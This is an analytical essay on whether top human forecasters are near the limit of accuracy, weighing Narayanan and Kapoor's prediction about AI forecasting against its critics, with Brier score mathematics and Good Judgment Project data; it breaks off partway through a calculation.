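# Superforecasters and the question of a human ceiling in forecasting

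## The claim that the best human forecasters are near the limit

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of estimating the probability of future events by weighing evidence, rather than by running a statistical model alone. The events are typically political or economic, such as whether a government will fall by June or whether a central bank will raise interest rates at its next meeting. Psychologists have measured how well people do this since the 1980s, and some people are much better at it than others. The best are called superforecasters. Whether anyone or anything could do much better is an open question, and since 2025 it has been a test case in a debate about how far artificial intelligence can surpass humans.

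In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next, according to the economist Tim Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). This made it unclear what their expertise amounted to, so Tetlock collected predictions from such people for about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Ed Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, Tetlock found that the supposed experts were not much good at prediction and that the confident pundits were the worst.

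In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, launched a forecasting tournament in which teams of researchers competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical questions. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project (GJP), which recruited thousands of volunteers over the internet. The volunteers were not chosen for past accuracy, but they were more educated than the general public. In experiments, Tetlock and Mellers randomly assigned some of them to take a short training course or to work in teams. After each year of the tournament, they named roughly the most accurate 2% of entrants superforecasters and had them work together. The GJP won the tournament, which ended in 2015, and a successor company, Good Judgment, now sells superforecasters' predictions.

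### How a tournament scores a forecast

A forecasting tournament puts the same questions to many people and scores their forecasts once the answers are known. The organisers write questions that will have a checkable answer by a fixed date, and they state in advance what will count as a yes. Clear questions are hard to write. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a superforecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. She gave him 5 to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in his wording. Entrants give each question a probability and can usually revise it as news comes in, so a good forecaster needs to start from a sensible number and notice when the world has changed.

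The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose one forecaster puts 80% on a ceasefire by December and another puts 60% on it. If the ceasefire comes, the bolder forecaster scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the more cautious one (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it does not come, they score 0.64 and 0.36. Lower is better, so boldness pays a little when it is right and costs a lot when it is wrong. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores exactly 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", and so runs from 0 to 2. Halving a score on that scale converts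 it.)

A good score depends on two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% happen. Discrimination is the ability to separate events that will happen from events that will not. A forecaster can have either without the other. If 30% of the events in a set of questions occur, someone who answers 30% every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and scores 0.21. Someone who gives 90% to every event that happens and 10% to every event that does not has perfect discrimination but poor calibration, because they are far too cautious, and scores 0.01.

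A simple formula can correct poor calibration but not a lack of discrimination. If a forecaster has a long record of giving 90% to events that always happened, the formula can adjust their later forecasts. It can't help someone who answers 30% to everything, because those answers don't show which events are more likely than others.

### The prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made their prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They argue that AI, like electricity or the internet, will transform society over decades, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They discuss forecasting in the second part of the essay, which covers how far AI could exceed human abilities.

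They start from chess. Machines dramatically outperform people at chess because people are slow, and a human who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that few real-world mental tasks are like this. In many others, they argue, there is a high "irreducible error", meaning error that nobody can avoid because the thing itself is partly random, and human performance is "essentially near that limit". They offer forecasting and persuasion as their two concrete cases. On forecasting, they predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at predicting geopolitical events, with elections as their example. (The matching prediction on persuasion concerns getting people to act against their own interest.)

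Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with trained humans rather than typical people, particularly with teams, and especially with teams that have "simple automated tools". This most naturally describes something like a group of superforecasters with software that combines their probabilities into one number. "Trained humans" alone could include any volunteer who has taken a short course, but the mention of teams and tools implies a much higher standard. Their critics at the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, read the phrase the same way. They accept it as a correct description of the state of the art, and their examples of the tools are Squiggle, a programming language for estimates under uncertainty, and the weighting algorithms of the forecasting website Metaculus.

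The word "simple" also matters. Elsewhere in the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response from 2026, objects that this is nearly true by definition, since every improvement in AI also improves the human who uses it. The objection is fair against the general claim but much weaker against the forecasting prediction, because a frontier AI system is not a simple automated tool, so the human side of the comparison does not improve each time a company releases a better model.

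The prediction is otherwise loose: it has no deadline, no probability, and no number to define "meaningfully". Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome and say they have not tried to quantify how likely it is. They admit that the prediction needs more precision, and say that it might have to allow some slack for calibration, which they call a well-known but minor human limitation. It is unclear how large a concession this is. If an AI system beat a superforecaster team only because the team's probabilities were a little too timid, a defender could say that a simple recalibration formula would have closed the gap. The defender could not say this if the AI system won through better discrimination.

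Narayanan and Kapoor care about the answer because it affects how hard AI will be to control. They argue that controlling AI systems that are not much more capable than people working with AI assistance would be far easier than controlling a machine that could out-think everyone.

### The reply

The main response came later in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which readers credit to Alexander, though it uses "we" throughout. He accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level, because exceptional forecasters have repeatedly surpassed what had seemed the best possible performance. He also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, since forecasting may not have much room for improvement and is more plausibly near a theoretical maximum than, for instance, energy generation.

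*AI is Not Normal Technology* also compares forecasting to predicting the structure of proteins, where accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The earlier limit was a human one rather than an irreducible one, which shows that a plateau is weak evidence of a ceiling. The analogy is imperfect because a protein's structure already exists when a scientist sets out to predict it, while the result of next year's election does not.

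In July 2026 Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he had thought about this prediction longer than any of Narayanan and Kapoor's others, without finding a decisive refutation. He called it a great test case. If AI reaches the level of the best humans and then flattens off, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too, at least in the near term. If it keeps climbing, we should worry that it will do the same elsewhere. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on the same blog, he put the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond top humans rather than level off at or slightly above them. He thinks it should be uncontroversial that the maximum lies above current human performance, if only by a fraction of a percent, because even the best forecaster sometimes has a bad day. He thinks it equally uncontroversial that no forecaster could be right about everything.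 On this account the disagreement is about how far above current human performance the maximum lies, so the lack of a number for "meaningfully" is a bigger problem than it first appears.

A limited search turned up no later statement by Narayanan and Kapoor on the forecasting prediction. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with the *AI 2027* team for Asterisk in November 2025, does not mention it. The closest passage is about benchmarks, the standardised tests developers use to measure AI systems. All the co-writers thought it possible that AI would outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and Narayanan and Kapoor added that such scores are a poor guide to performance at real work. That reservation applies only partly to forecasting tournaments, because their questions are about real events and nobody can look up the answers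 beforehand. But somebody still has to choose questions that will resolve cleanly, and Narayanan and Kapoor had complained in the original essay that this pushes question writers towards narrow milestones. In May 2026 they were still defending their wider framework in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after the essay, where they wrote about labour markets and the misuse of AI.

### What a ceiling would be

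Both sides talk of a limit, and the Brier score makes it possible to say what one would be. Suppose that, given everything a forecaster could have found out at the time, the right probability for some event is q. A forecaster who states the probability f then has an expected score of

q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is the irreducible error, which does not depend on the forecaster and remains even for someone who states exactly the right probability. The term (f − q)² is the penalty for stating the wrong one. If q is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, the best possible. A forecaster who says 90% can expect 0.25, the same as one who says 50%.

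The ceiling is the best expected accuracy that any forecaster could reach on a given set of questions with the information obtainable at the time. Lower Brier scores are better, so the ceiling corresponds to the lowest possible expected Brier score. This is the average of q(1 − q) over the questions, where q is the probability of each event given that information. A forecaster's headroom is the gap between their expected score and this minimum, which equals the average of (f − q)², where f is the forecaster's probability for each event.

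The ceiling on accuracy depends on the questions. If all the events were coin tosses, the best expected score would be 0.25. If each had a chance of either 2% or 98%, it would be about 0.02. Alexander similarly argues that a perfect record on predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive, so one can only compare forecasters with each other, on the same questions.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody observes q. The record shows only whether the event happened, as a 1 or a 0. A team that averages 0.15 on some set of questions could be very close to the ceiling or far short of it, and its score would be the same either way. This is why people who accept all the same tournament results can disagree for so long about how much room for improvement remains.

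The claim also depends on what counts as "obtainable at the time". Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 because their measurements were imprecise, and further measurement settled the question. They think an analyst's 10% estimate of the risk of nuclear war in the next decade largely reflects uncertainty about how the future will happen to unfold, which further observation is unlikely to resolve. The AI Futures Project considers this a difference of degree, because unknown facts, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon, could be decisive for war as well.

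For the purpose of scoring forecasters, the two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. A plan that exists only in a leader's head is a fact, but no outside forecaster can learn of it, so it adds to the irreducible error. If nobody on the team had time to read a report in a provincial newspaper, any accuracy it would have added counts as headroom, because the team could have obtained it.

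This bears on the argument from chess. Narayanan and Kapoor treat speed as irrelevant to most tasks, but people read slowly, and an AI forecasting system from the company FutureSearch cited 212 sources in the five minutes it took to answer Alexander's question about colds. That speed helps only if further reading would still change a good team's forecast after the team has read all it has time for. If the forecast would hardly change, the example does little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

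### Two distances

Participants in the dispute tend to merge two questions: how far typical people are below the best forecasters, and how far the best forecasters are below the ceiling.

Tournaments can directly compare superforecasters with typical people, because both groups forecast the same events and receive scores. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could separate what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. The gap between the two groups is wide, but the researchers could measure it without knowing where the ceiling was.

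Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about the gap between the best human forecasters and the ceiling. It is compatible with any gap between typical and exceptional forecasters, because their standard is trained teams. The AI Futures Project objects that there is "no 'human level' for forecasting", because exceptional people greatly exceed average skill. This is correct but does not yet count against the claim. *AI is Not Normal Technology* confuses the two gaps more clearly. It declares the prediction "already being falsified" because AI systems had passed the median public forecaster and trailed superforecasters by about 20%. Those results do not falsify the prediction, because the median member of the public was never the standard and the systems had not outperformed superforecasters.

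Those figures are now out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a likely tie in July 2026, though Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could still be right if AI outperformed the public and matched the best teams, or even did slightly better than them. Only a clear AI lead over those teams on the same geopolitical questions would refute it, and an AI system could sustain such a lead only if the teams' forecasts left substantial room for improvement.

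## What a gap between forecasters can and cannot show

The formula for the expected Brier score, q(1 − q) + (f − q)², follows from a little algebra. If the event happens, which has probability q, a forecaster who said f scores (1 − f)². If it doesn't happen, the forecaster scores f². Weighting these scores by q and 1 − q and adding them gives q − 2qf + f², which equals q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

People who forecast the same events face the same irreducible error, q(1 − q), so subtracting one group's expected score from another's cancels that term and leaves only the difference in headroom. If superforecasters beat ordinary forecasters by 0.05, ordinary forecasters must have at least 0.05 of headroom, but the superforecasters might have none or a lot.

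### The same gap over different floors

Suppose ordinary forecasters average 0.22 on a set of questions and superforecasters average 0.17. (These are illustrative numbers, not tournament results.) If the best attainable probability is always either 80% or 20%, nobody can expect to score below 0.16. Ordinary forecasters could then expect to improve by at most 0.06, and superforecasters achieve 0.05 of that, or 83%. If the best attainable probability is always either 90% or 10%, the lowest expected score is 0.09, and the same improvement of 0.05 is only 38% of what was possible. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which the obtainable information settles every question.

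| Best attainable probabilities | Lowest expected score | Ordinary forecasters' headroom | Superforecasters' headroom | Share of removable error that superforecasters have removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 83% |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 38% |
| 100% or 0% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 23% |

Since headroom is an average of squared distances, its square root gives a typical distance in probability. With headroom of 0.01, the superforecasters' probabilities are typically about 10 percentage points away from the best attainable ones, and with 0.08, about 28 points.

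Examining the individual forecasts would not show how close the superforecasters are to the best attainable probabilities. Suppose they answer either 78% or 22% to every question, and events happen exactly as often as they say, which gives them a score of 0.17. They could get this record by putting about one event in thirty on the wrong side of 50% if the best attainable probabilities are 80% and 20%, or about one in seven if they are 90% and 10%. The organisers would have the same list of forecasts and outcomes in both cases, so they could not work out from that list alone which case they were in.

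The same problem comes up wherever people try to predict social outcomes. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, describe a "skill world", in which stable qualities explain nearly all the differences in success, and a "luck world", in which they explain very little. Either world could produce the same spread of a few big successes and many failures. Likewise, predictions may be bad because the model is poor, which more effort can fix, or because nobody could have foreseen the outcome, which it can't.

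The discussion so far concerns expected scores, but actual scores also depend on luck. If the right probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 60% and one who says 80% have the same expected score. But if the event happens, the first scores 0.16 and the second 0.04. Over a few dozen questions, differences like this can easily create a gap between equally skilled people. A gap therefore proves headroom for the lower group only if it persists over many questions, including questions that were not used to choose the upper group.

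### Why good calibration is not enough

Superforecasters are well calibrated, but they could still have a lot of room to improve, because someone who always states the base rate (the overall share of such events that happen) is well calibrated too.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a less extreme example from medicine. A tool assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of people, and 60% of them do have cancer, so the tool is calibrated. But the group could consist of two equal subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. In that case the tool scores 0.24, while a doctor who could tell the subgroups apart would score 0.08. The tool's score could therefore improve by 0.16 even though its calibration is perfect.

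In the statistics of machine learning, this kind of headroom is called "grouping loss". The forecaster has grouped events with different probabilities and given them all the same number. A forecaster's total headroom is the grouping loss plus the loss from poor calibration. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) describes grouping loss as the gap between the information someone could observe and the information they used. Calibration is easy to check by counting how often events happened at each stated probability, but grouping loss is much harder to measure because it depends on the unknown q.

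Discrimination doesn't settle whether forecasters have reached a ceiling either. Tournament researchers often split the Brier score into terms for calibration, discrimination, and what Allan Murphy called "uncertainty". *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* reviews this breakdown, which Murphy published in 1973. The uncertainty term is the score of someone who always gives the base rate, not the lowest score a well-informed forecaster could reach. If half the events happen, it equals 0.25. Superforecasters who score 0.17 are then 0.08 better than someone who always gives the base rate, but this doesn't show how much further anyone could improve.

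### A ceiling for which questions?

The AI Futures Project points out that a god with complete foreknowledge would put every risk at either 0% or 100%, so its lowest expected score on any set of questions would be zero. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the statistical literature, notes that an ordinary predictor's irreducible error is zero only if the available information is enough to determine the outcome. Error is therefore irreducible only relative to a specified set of information.

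Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, defines the limit on prediction only for a stated body of information and a stated distance into the future. He uses a logarithmic score rather than the Brier score, but the same reasoning applies to both. He shows that summarising or discarding information can never raise the limit. A forecaster who reads only headlines therefore can't have a higher limit than one who has the full articles, although the headline reader may do better in practice if the full articles confuse the other forecaster.

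The time horizon matters as much as the information. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes a forecasting test for AI models, notes that an event can be highly uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before the answer is due. A forecaster who answers late can therefore get a better raw score than a more skilful one who answers early. The test excludes forecasts from the last three hours and uses the prediction market's price when each forecast was made as a rough guide to how hard the question was at that time.

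Events are usually harder to predict the further ahead they are, but accuracy falls at different rates for different subjects. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts and educated generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The experts beat the generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster on topics where expertise gave no advantage in the shorter term. The evidence is limited because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, but it suggests that no single ceiling applies to all geopolitical events.

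The gap between forecasters also depends on the questions they are asked. Tetlock and his co-writers say that a fair test of expertise needs questions in a "Goldilocks zone" of difficulty. Naming the US president 25 years in advance is too hard for anyone, while seeing that North Korea was a greater proliferation risk than Ireland is too easy. Good and mediocre forecasters will get similar scores on both kinds of question. A small gap can therefore mean that everyone is near the ceiling, or that everyone is missing the same things. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about forecasts of an election next week and still be wrong about forecasts of nuclear proliferation over the next decade.

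### What the general arguments support

The AI Futures Project gave several reasons to doubt that the best forecasters have reached the ceiling. One is that there is no single human level of forecasting skill. This shows that forecasting world events isn't like forecasting the roll of a fair die, where everyone knows the right probability and nobody can improve on it. But differences between forecasters don't show how close the best ones are to the ceiling, which is also why the gap of 0.05 fits every row of the table.

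Another reason is that talent has a long tail. The best person in a village of 100 will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. This argument has some merit, because the Good Judgment Project searched among thousands of volunteers, and most people have never entered a forecasting tournament. There are probably better forecasters alive than any that Tetlock and Mellers found. But they may be only slightly more accurate. If each rarer level of talent halves the remaining distance to the ceiling, the best person in the world will beat the best in the city by very little. To meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, a newly found forecaster would also have to beat a team of superforecasters, and a good team usually does better than its members do individually.

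The AI Futures Project compares belief in a human ceiling to seeing that the fastest runner can reach 25 miles per hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. The comparison assumes that forecasters are far from the limit, which is what it needs to show. Light is more than twenty million times faster than any sprinter, but a team that scores 0.17 can improve by at most 0.17, and by less if the outcomes are partly unpredictable. Because the scoring scale has a fixed end, a team near that end would be much less surprising than a runner near the speed of light.

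Its argument from evolution is that humans were not selected for good Brier scores, so it would be a coincidence if they had ended up with the best possible ones. This is a good reason not to assume that humans are exactly at the ceiling, but a poor reason to think they are far below it, because some ceilings are easy to reach. Evolution didn't select for noughts and crosses either, and most adults can learn to play it perfectly in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much of geopolitics is so random that careful people soon learn everything that would help them predict it. That could be true whatever our ancestors evolved to do. Moreover, the GJP selected superforecasters specifically for their Brier scores.

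### The record of past bests

The AI Futures Project makes a more direct argument from history. It supposes that Narayanan and Kapoor would have placed the upper limit of forecasting at professional pundits if they had been writing in 1980, at individual superforecasters in 2010, and at unassisted teams of superforecasters in 2020. It argues that they would have been wrong each time, so they are probably wrong now.

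Tetlock began to study forecasting in the 1980s, but he did not find superforecasters then, so the dates in the AI Futures Project's account don't work. It says that he began around 1985 and identified a small population of superforecasters who outperformed the previous best. Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015) dates his first large study to 1983–2003, and the participants were 284 experts and pundits. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that these experts had difficulty outperforming even simple statistical models. The study also did not measure peak performance. Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part, so there were no public winners and losers.

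Tetlock called the experts who did better than others "foxes", after the saying that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. But the foxes "only barely beat simple algorithms" such as always predicting no change, according to a passage from his later book reproduced in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*. Alexander had described this correctly in a book review on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, writing that the foxes did a little better than chance and calling their success "very moderate".

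Superforecasters came 25 years later, with the IARPA tournament that began in 2011. Nobody in 2010 could have named individual superforecasters as the limit, because Tetlock and Mellers had not yet identified any. (Alexander repeats this date in Astral Codex Ten, where he guesses what people "in 2010" would have thought of professional superforecasters.) There was also no long era of unassisted teams, because in the first few years of the tournament the GJP was already combining forecasts with an extremizing algorithm, which moves the combined probability away from 50%.

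With the dates corrected, the history contains fewer broken records. The better pundits of 1980 barely beat a rule that predicted no change, so they were the best available forecasters only by a low standard. Individual superforecasters, teams and algorithms all emerged from one project within a few years. The AI Futures Project names Metaculus's weighting algorithms and Squiggle as later advances, but gives no figure for how much either improved on the GJP's best methods. This leaves one large, well-documented improvement, which happened when an intelligence agency first paid researchers to compete for the most accurate forecasts. It shows that people had been far too ready to treat earlier performance as normal, but it could equally be the easy part of the progress, with little to follow.

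Forecasters can keep breaking records even as their scores approach a limit. Suppose that the lowest possible expected score is 0.17, and that successive generations of forecasters score 0.25, 0.21, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.175. Each generation halves the remaining distance, so anyone who says the limit has been reached is wrong, but by the fifth generation they are wrong by only 0.005. Past records are therefore good evidence that somebody will beat the current one, but much weaker evidence of how large the improvement will be. The size matters because Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that AI will not *meaningfully* outperform trained humans.

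Alexander points out that if the best humans play chess at 99% of the optimum and machines at 99.9%, the machines could still win every game. A forecasting tournament's ranking can likewise make a small difference in skill look large, because a forecaster who is slightly but reliably better will finish first if there are enough questions.

The general arguments therefore provide a moderate case against a ceiling at exactly the present human level. They make it likely that someone will do at least slightly better than today's best teams, but they give little reason to prefer one row of the table to another. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that performance is "essentially near" the limit also needs a reason to prefer the first row, and tournament scores can't provide one.

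### Evidence that would bear on the best forecasters

When forecasts are scored by squared error, the average of several superforecasters' forecasts scores better than the forecasters do on average, and the improvement exactly equals the variance of their forecasts. Suppose one superforecaster says 60% and another says 80%. If the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, they average 0.50 and the 70% forecast scores 0.49. The gain is 0.01 either way. So whenever superforecasters disagree about a question, they have room to improve as individuals, by an average of at least the variance of their forecasts.

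This does not yet count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who allow the humans a team and simple tools. For them, the question is whether a better way of combining the forecasts would still improve the team's final number. Tetlock and his colleagues explain in the long-range study why the method matters. If forecasters have the same information and disagree because of noise, meaning random variation in how they turn evidence into numbers, a simple average will cancel most of their errors. If they disagree because each knows something different, an average loses some of that knowledge, and a better algorithm can improve on it. A large further gain from such an algorithm would show that the averaged forecast was well below the ceiling.

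Noise in the team's final forecast also leaves room for improvement, because by definition it is unrelated to the outcome. If members' errors are independent, averaging the forecasts of a twelve-person team, the size the GJP used, cuts the noise variance to a twelfth of a single member's. But averaging does not reduce an error that all twelve share. A team with no noise and nothing more to gain from aggregation might be at the ceiling, or its members might all have misread the same government in the same way.

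Checking forecasts against information the forecasters didn't use would expose some of the errors they share. Perez-Lebel and his colleagues propose a test of this kind for AI classifiers, and it should work for people as well. An analyst would take all the events to which a team gave 70% and divide them by some fact that was available at the time, such as whether the country had held a competitive election before. If the two groups are the same size, and 60% of the events in one happened and 80% in the other, the team had at least 0.01 of headroom on those questions. To prove headroom, the division must also hold for new questions, because anyone who tries enough divisions will find one that fits the old ones. A failed division proves little, because a different fact might have worked.

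If the gaps between tiers of forecasters shrank toward the top, that would be some evidence for a nearby ceiling. For example, superforecasters might be far better than ordinary forecasters, their teams a bit better than the individuals, and the best team in the world barely better than an average superforecaster team. This evidence would be weaker than it looks, because each tier uses much the same methods, and the gaps might shrink only because those methods are reaching their limits. The scale can also make gaps appear to shrink or hold steady. Alexander puts professional superforecasters at 35 on a scale derived from Metaculus scores, and Samotsvety, a team of unusually successful forecasters, at between 40 and 50. He notes that the scale is logarithmic, so equal steps represent less real progress higher up, and that the figure of 50 rests on a track record the team published partly to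 advertise itself. A proper comparison would need Brier scores from the same questions on the same dates.

The most informative result would be a non-human forecaster outperforming the best human teams. If an AI system beat such a team by 0.03 on the same questions with the same information, the team must have had room to improve by at least 0.03. The lead would have to persist on new questions and remain after a simple recalibration of the team's probabilities, since Narayanan and Kapoor might accept that recalibration could improve the team's score a little. A tie wouldn't show which side is right. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described an AI system as indistinguishable from superforecasters, while *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) put AI systems above the public but below Metaculus's pro forecasters. Both results are compatible with a ceiling just above the best humans and with one far above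 them.

For Narayanan and Kapoor, the best evidence would be several AI systems with different designs leveling off close to the scores of the best human teams, and staying there while the same systems kept improving at other tasks. Even then, the systems could have leveled off there because they had inherited human blind spots, since they learn largely from what people have written and read much of the same news.

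## How far superforecasters lead in tournaments, and whether the lead lasts

The most useful data on how far superforecasters lead ordinary forecasters come from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast about 500 geopolitical events. The lead was large and lasting, but some of it came from what the researchers did for superforecasters after choosing them, and some from how hard superforecasters worked.

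### How the researchers chose them

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the project recruited between 2,200 and 3,900 people through professional societies, alumni associations and word of mouth. After the first year, Tetlock and Mellers ranked the entrants by accuracy, named the top 60 as superforecasters and divided them into five elite teams. They selected the top 2% again at the end of each later year.

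The people superforecasters beat were not typical of the general public. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 volunteers who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 forecasts. Entry required a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. On a short test of abstract reasoning they averaged 8.56 out of 12, against 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. On a test of whether people can resist an obvious but wrong answer, they did about as well as students at MIT. Superforecasters' lead over these volunteers therefore probably understates their lead over the general public.

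To limit the role of luck in such a ranking, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise anyone with the resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and select the top 2%. The GJP used roughly this method.

### The size of the gap

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives scores for three groups in the last three years of the tournament. The data cover more than 750,000 forecasts by over 1,700 people, each of whom answered at least 25 questions.

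| Group | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.162 |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 0.100 |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 0.032 |

The superforecasters' mean score is about half that of untrained individuals and about a third lower than that of trained teams. Nobody was named a superforecaster until the first year was over, so these scores exclude the results used to select the original 60. That rules out the most obvious way luck could have created the gap.

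The median score for untrained individuals was about 0.16, which is what someone would score by putting 60% on the outcome that occurs. The median for trained teams corresponds to putting 68% on the right outcome, and the median for superforecasters to 82%. The superforecasters' mean is almost three times their median, which suggests that a few bad misses account for much of their remaining error.

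Talent may explain only part of why superforecasters make half as much error as other volunteers. Untrained individuals trailed superforecasters by 0.096 and trained teams, whose members had no special record, by 0.053. Training and teamwork may account for that 0.053, more than half of the gap, leaving 0.043 for talent and the other advantages superforecasters had.

The same chapter describes a test of whether the superforecasters' precise probabilities were informative. The researchers sorted each forecast into one of seven equal bands and replaced it with the band's midpoint, so that 3% and 10% became the same number. This raised the mean error of untrained individuals by 0.5%, trained teams by 3.3%, and superforecasters by 10.4%. The superforecasters' fine distinctions therefore contained real information, which would be hard to explain if they had just been bold and lucky.

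The lead also appears when researchers compare whole crowds. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, elite crowds had a large advantage over crowds three times their size made up of less accurate forecasters, both when people stated probabilities and when they traded in a prediction market. The choice of crowd mattered substantially more than the choice between the two methods.

### Three hundred days against sixty

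In the best-known description of the gap, Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters' discrimination was as good 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters' was 60 days ahead. Correcting ordinary forecasters' calibration would not have closed this gap.

A lead in days can make a difference in accuracy sound larger or smaller than it is. Suppose ordinary forecasters learn little about most events until the last two months, so their accuracy at 300 days is only slightly worse than at 60. A forecaster who is slightly better than them at every date would appear to be 240 days ahead. If accuracy rises steeply throughout the year, the same 240 days would mean a big difference in skill. The figure probably also depends on relatively few questions. In the first two years, questions stayed open for an average of 109 days and the longest lasted 418, so nobody could have forecast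 most of them 300 days before the answer.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) reports a similar result from comparing the company's superforecasters with users of Good Judgment Open, its public forecasting website. The superforecasters had lower average error however long before a question was resolved they made their forecasts, and their forecasts up to 300 days ahead were more accurate than the users' forecasts at 30 days. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. Anyone can join the website, and its users may put in far less work than professionals.

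Good Judgment also examined cases in which users of the public site gave 100% to the wrong outcome. Superforecasters averaged 0.61 in those cases (1.22 on the scale that runs to 2), which is the score for putting 78% on the wrong outcome. They scored better than the users who had been certain, but this is partly due to how the cases were chosen. Those users had the worst possible score in every case, so superforecasters could only tie with them or do better. The superforecasters' average also suggests that when the public was confidently wrong, they were often wrong in the same direction.

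### What luck would have predicted

If the first-year ranking had been pure luck, the top 60 would have been average in the second year, and only one or two of them would have made the top 2% again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average next time because the luck in their first score doesn't repeat, and they fall back further when luck played a larger part in that score.

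The 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues provides good evidence of how much luck was involved, because its main analysis covered 743 volunteers and left out the elite teams. Entrants chose their own questions, so raw scores would have rewarded people who picked easy ones. The researchers therefore rescaled the scores on each question to show how far above or below average each person was. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people do well or badly across questions, was 0.88. It would be near 0 if accuracy were mostly luck and 1 if there were no luck.

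They also identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when the average entrant had attempted only 15. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups stayed 0.54 apart on the rescaled measure. If the early rankings had been pure luck, the expected gap would have been zero. If they had been perfect, it would have been about 0.9, assuming that skill roughly follows a bell curve. An average of 15 answers per forecaster therefore revealed more than half of the lasting difference between the groups.

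AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, with some regression to the mean. That is about 42 people out of 60, too many for luck alone to explain. The 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues goes further and describes superforecasters as "defying expectations of regression toward the mean". Both accounts could be true, since a group can maintain its average while almost a third of its members drop out of the top ranks.

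In fact, 70% looks too high for skill alone. If skill is stable, an alpha of 0.88 over two years implies a correlation between one year's scores and the next of about

0.88 / (2 − 0.88) ≈ 0.79

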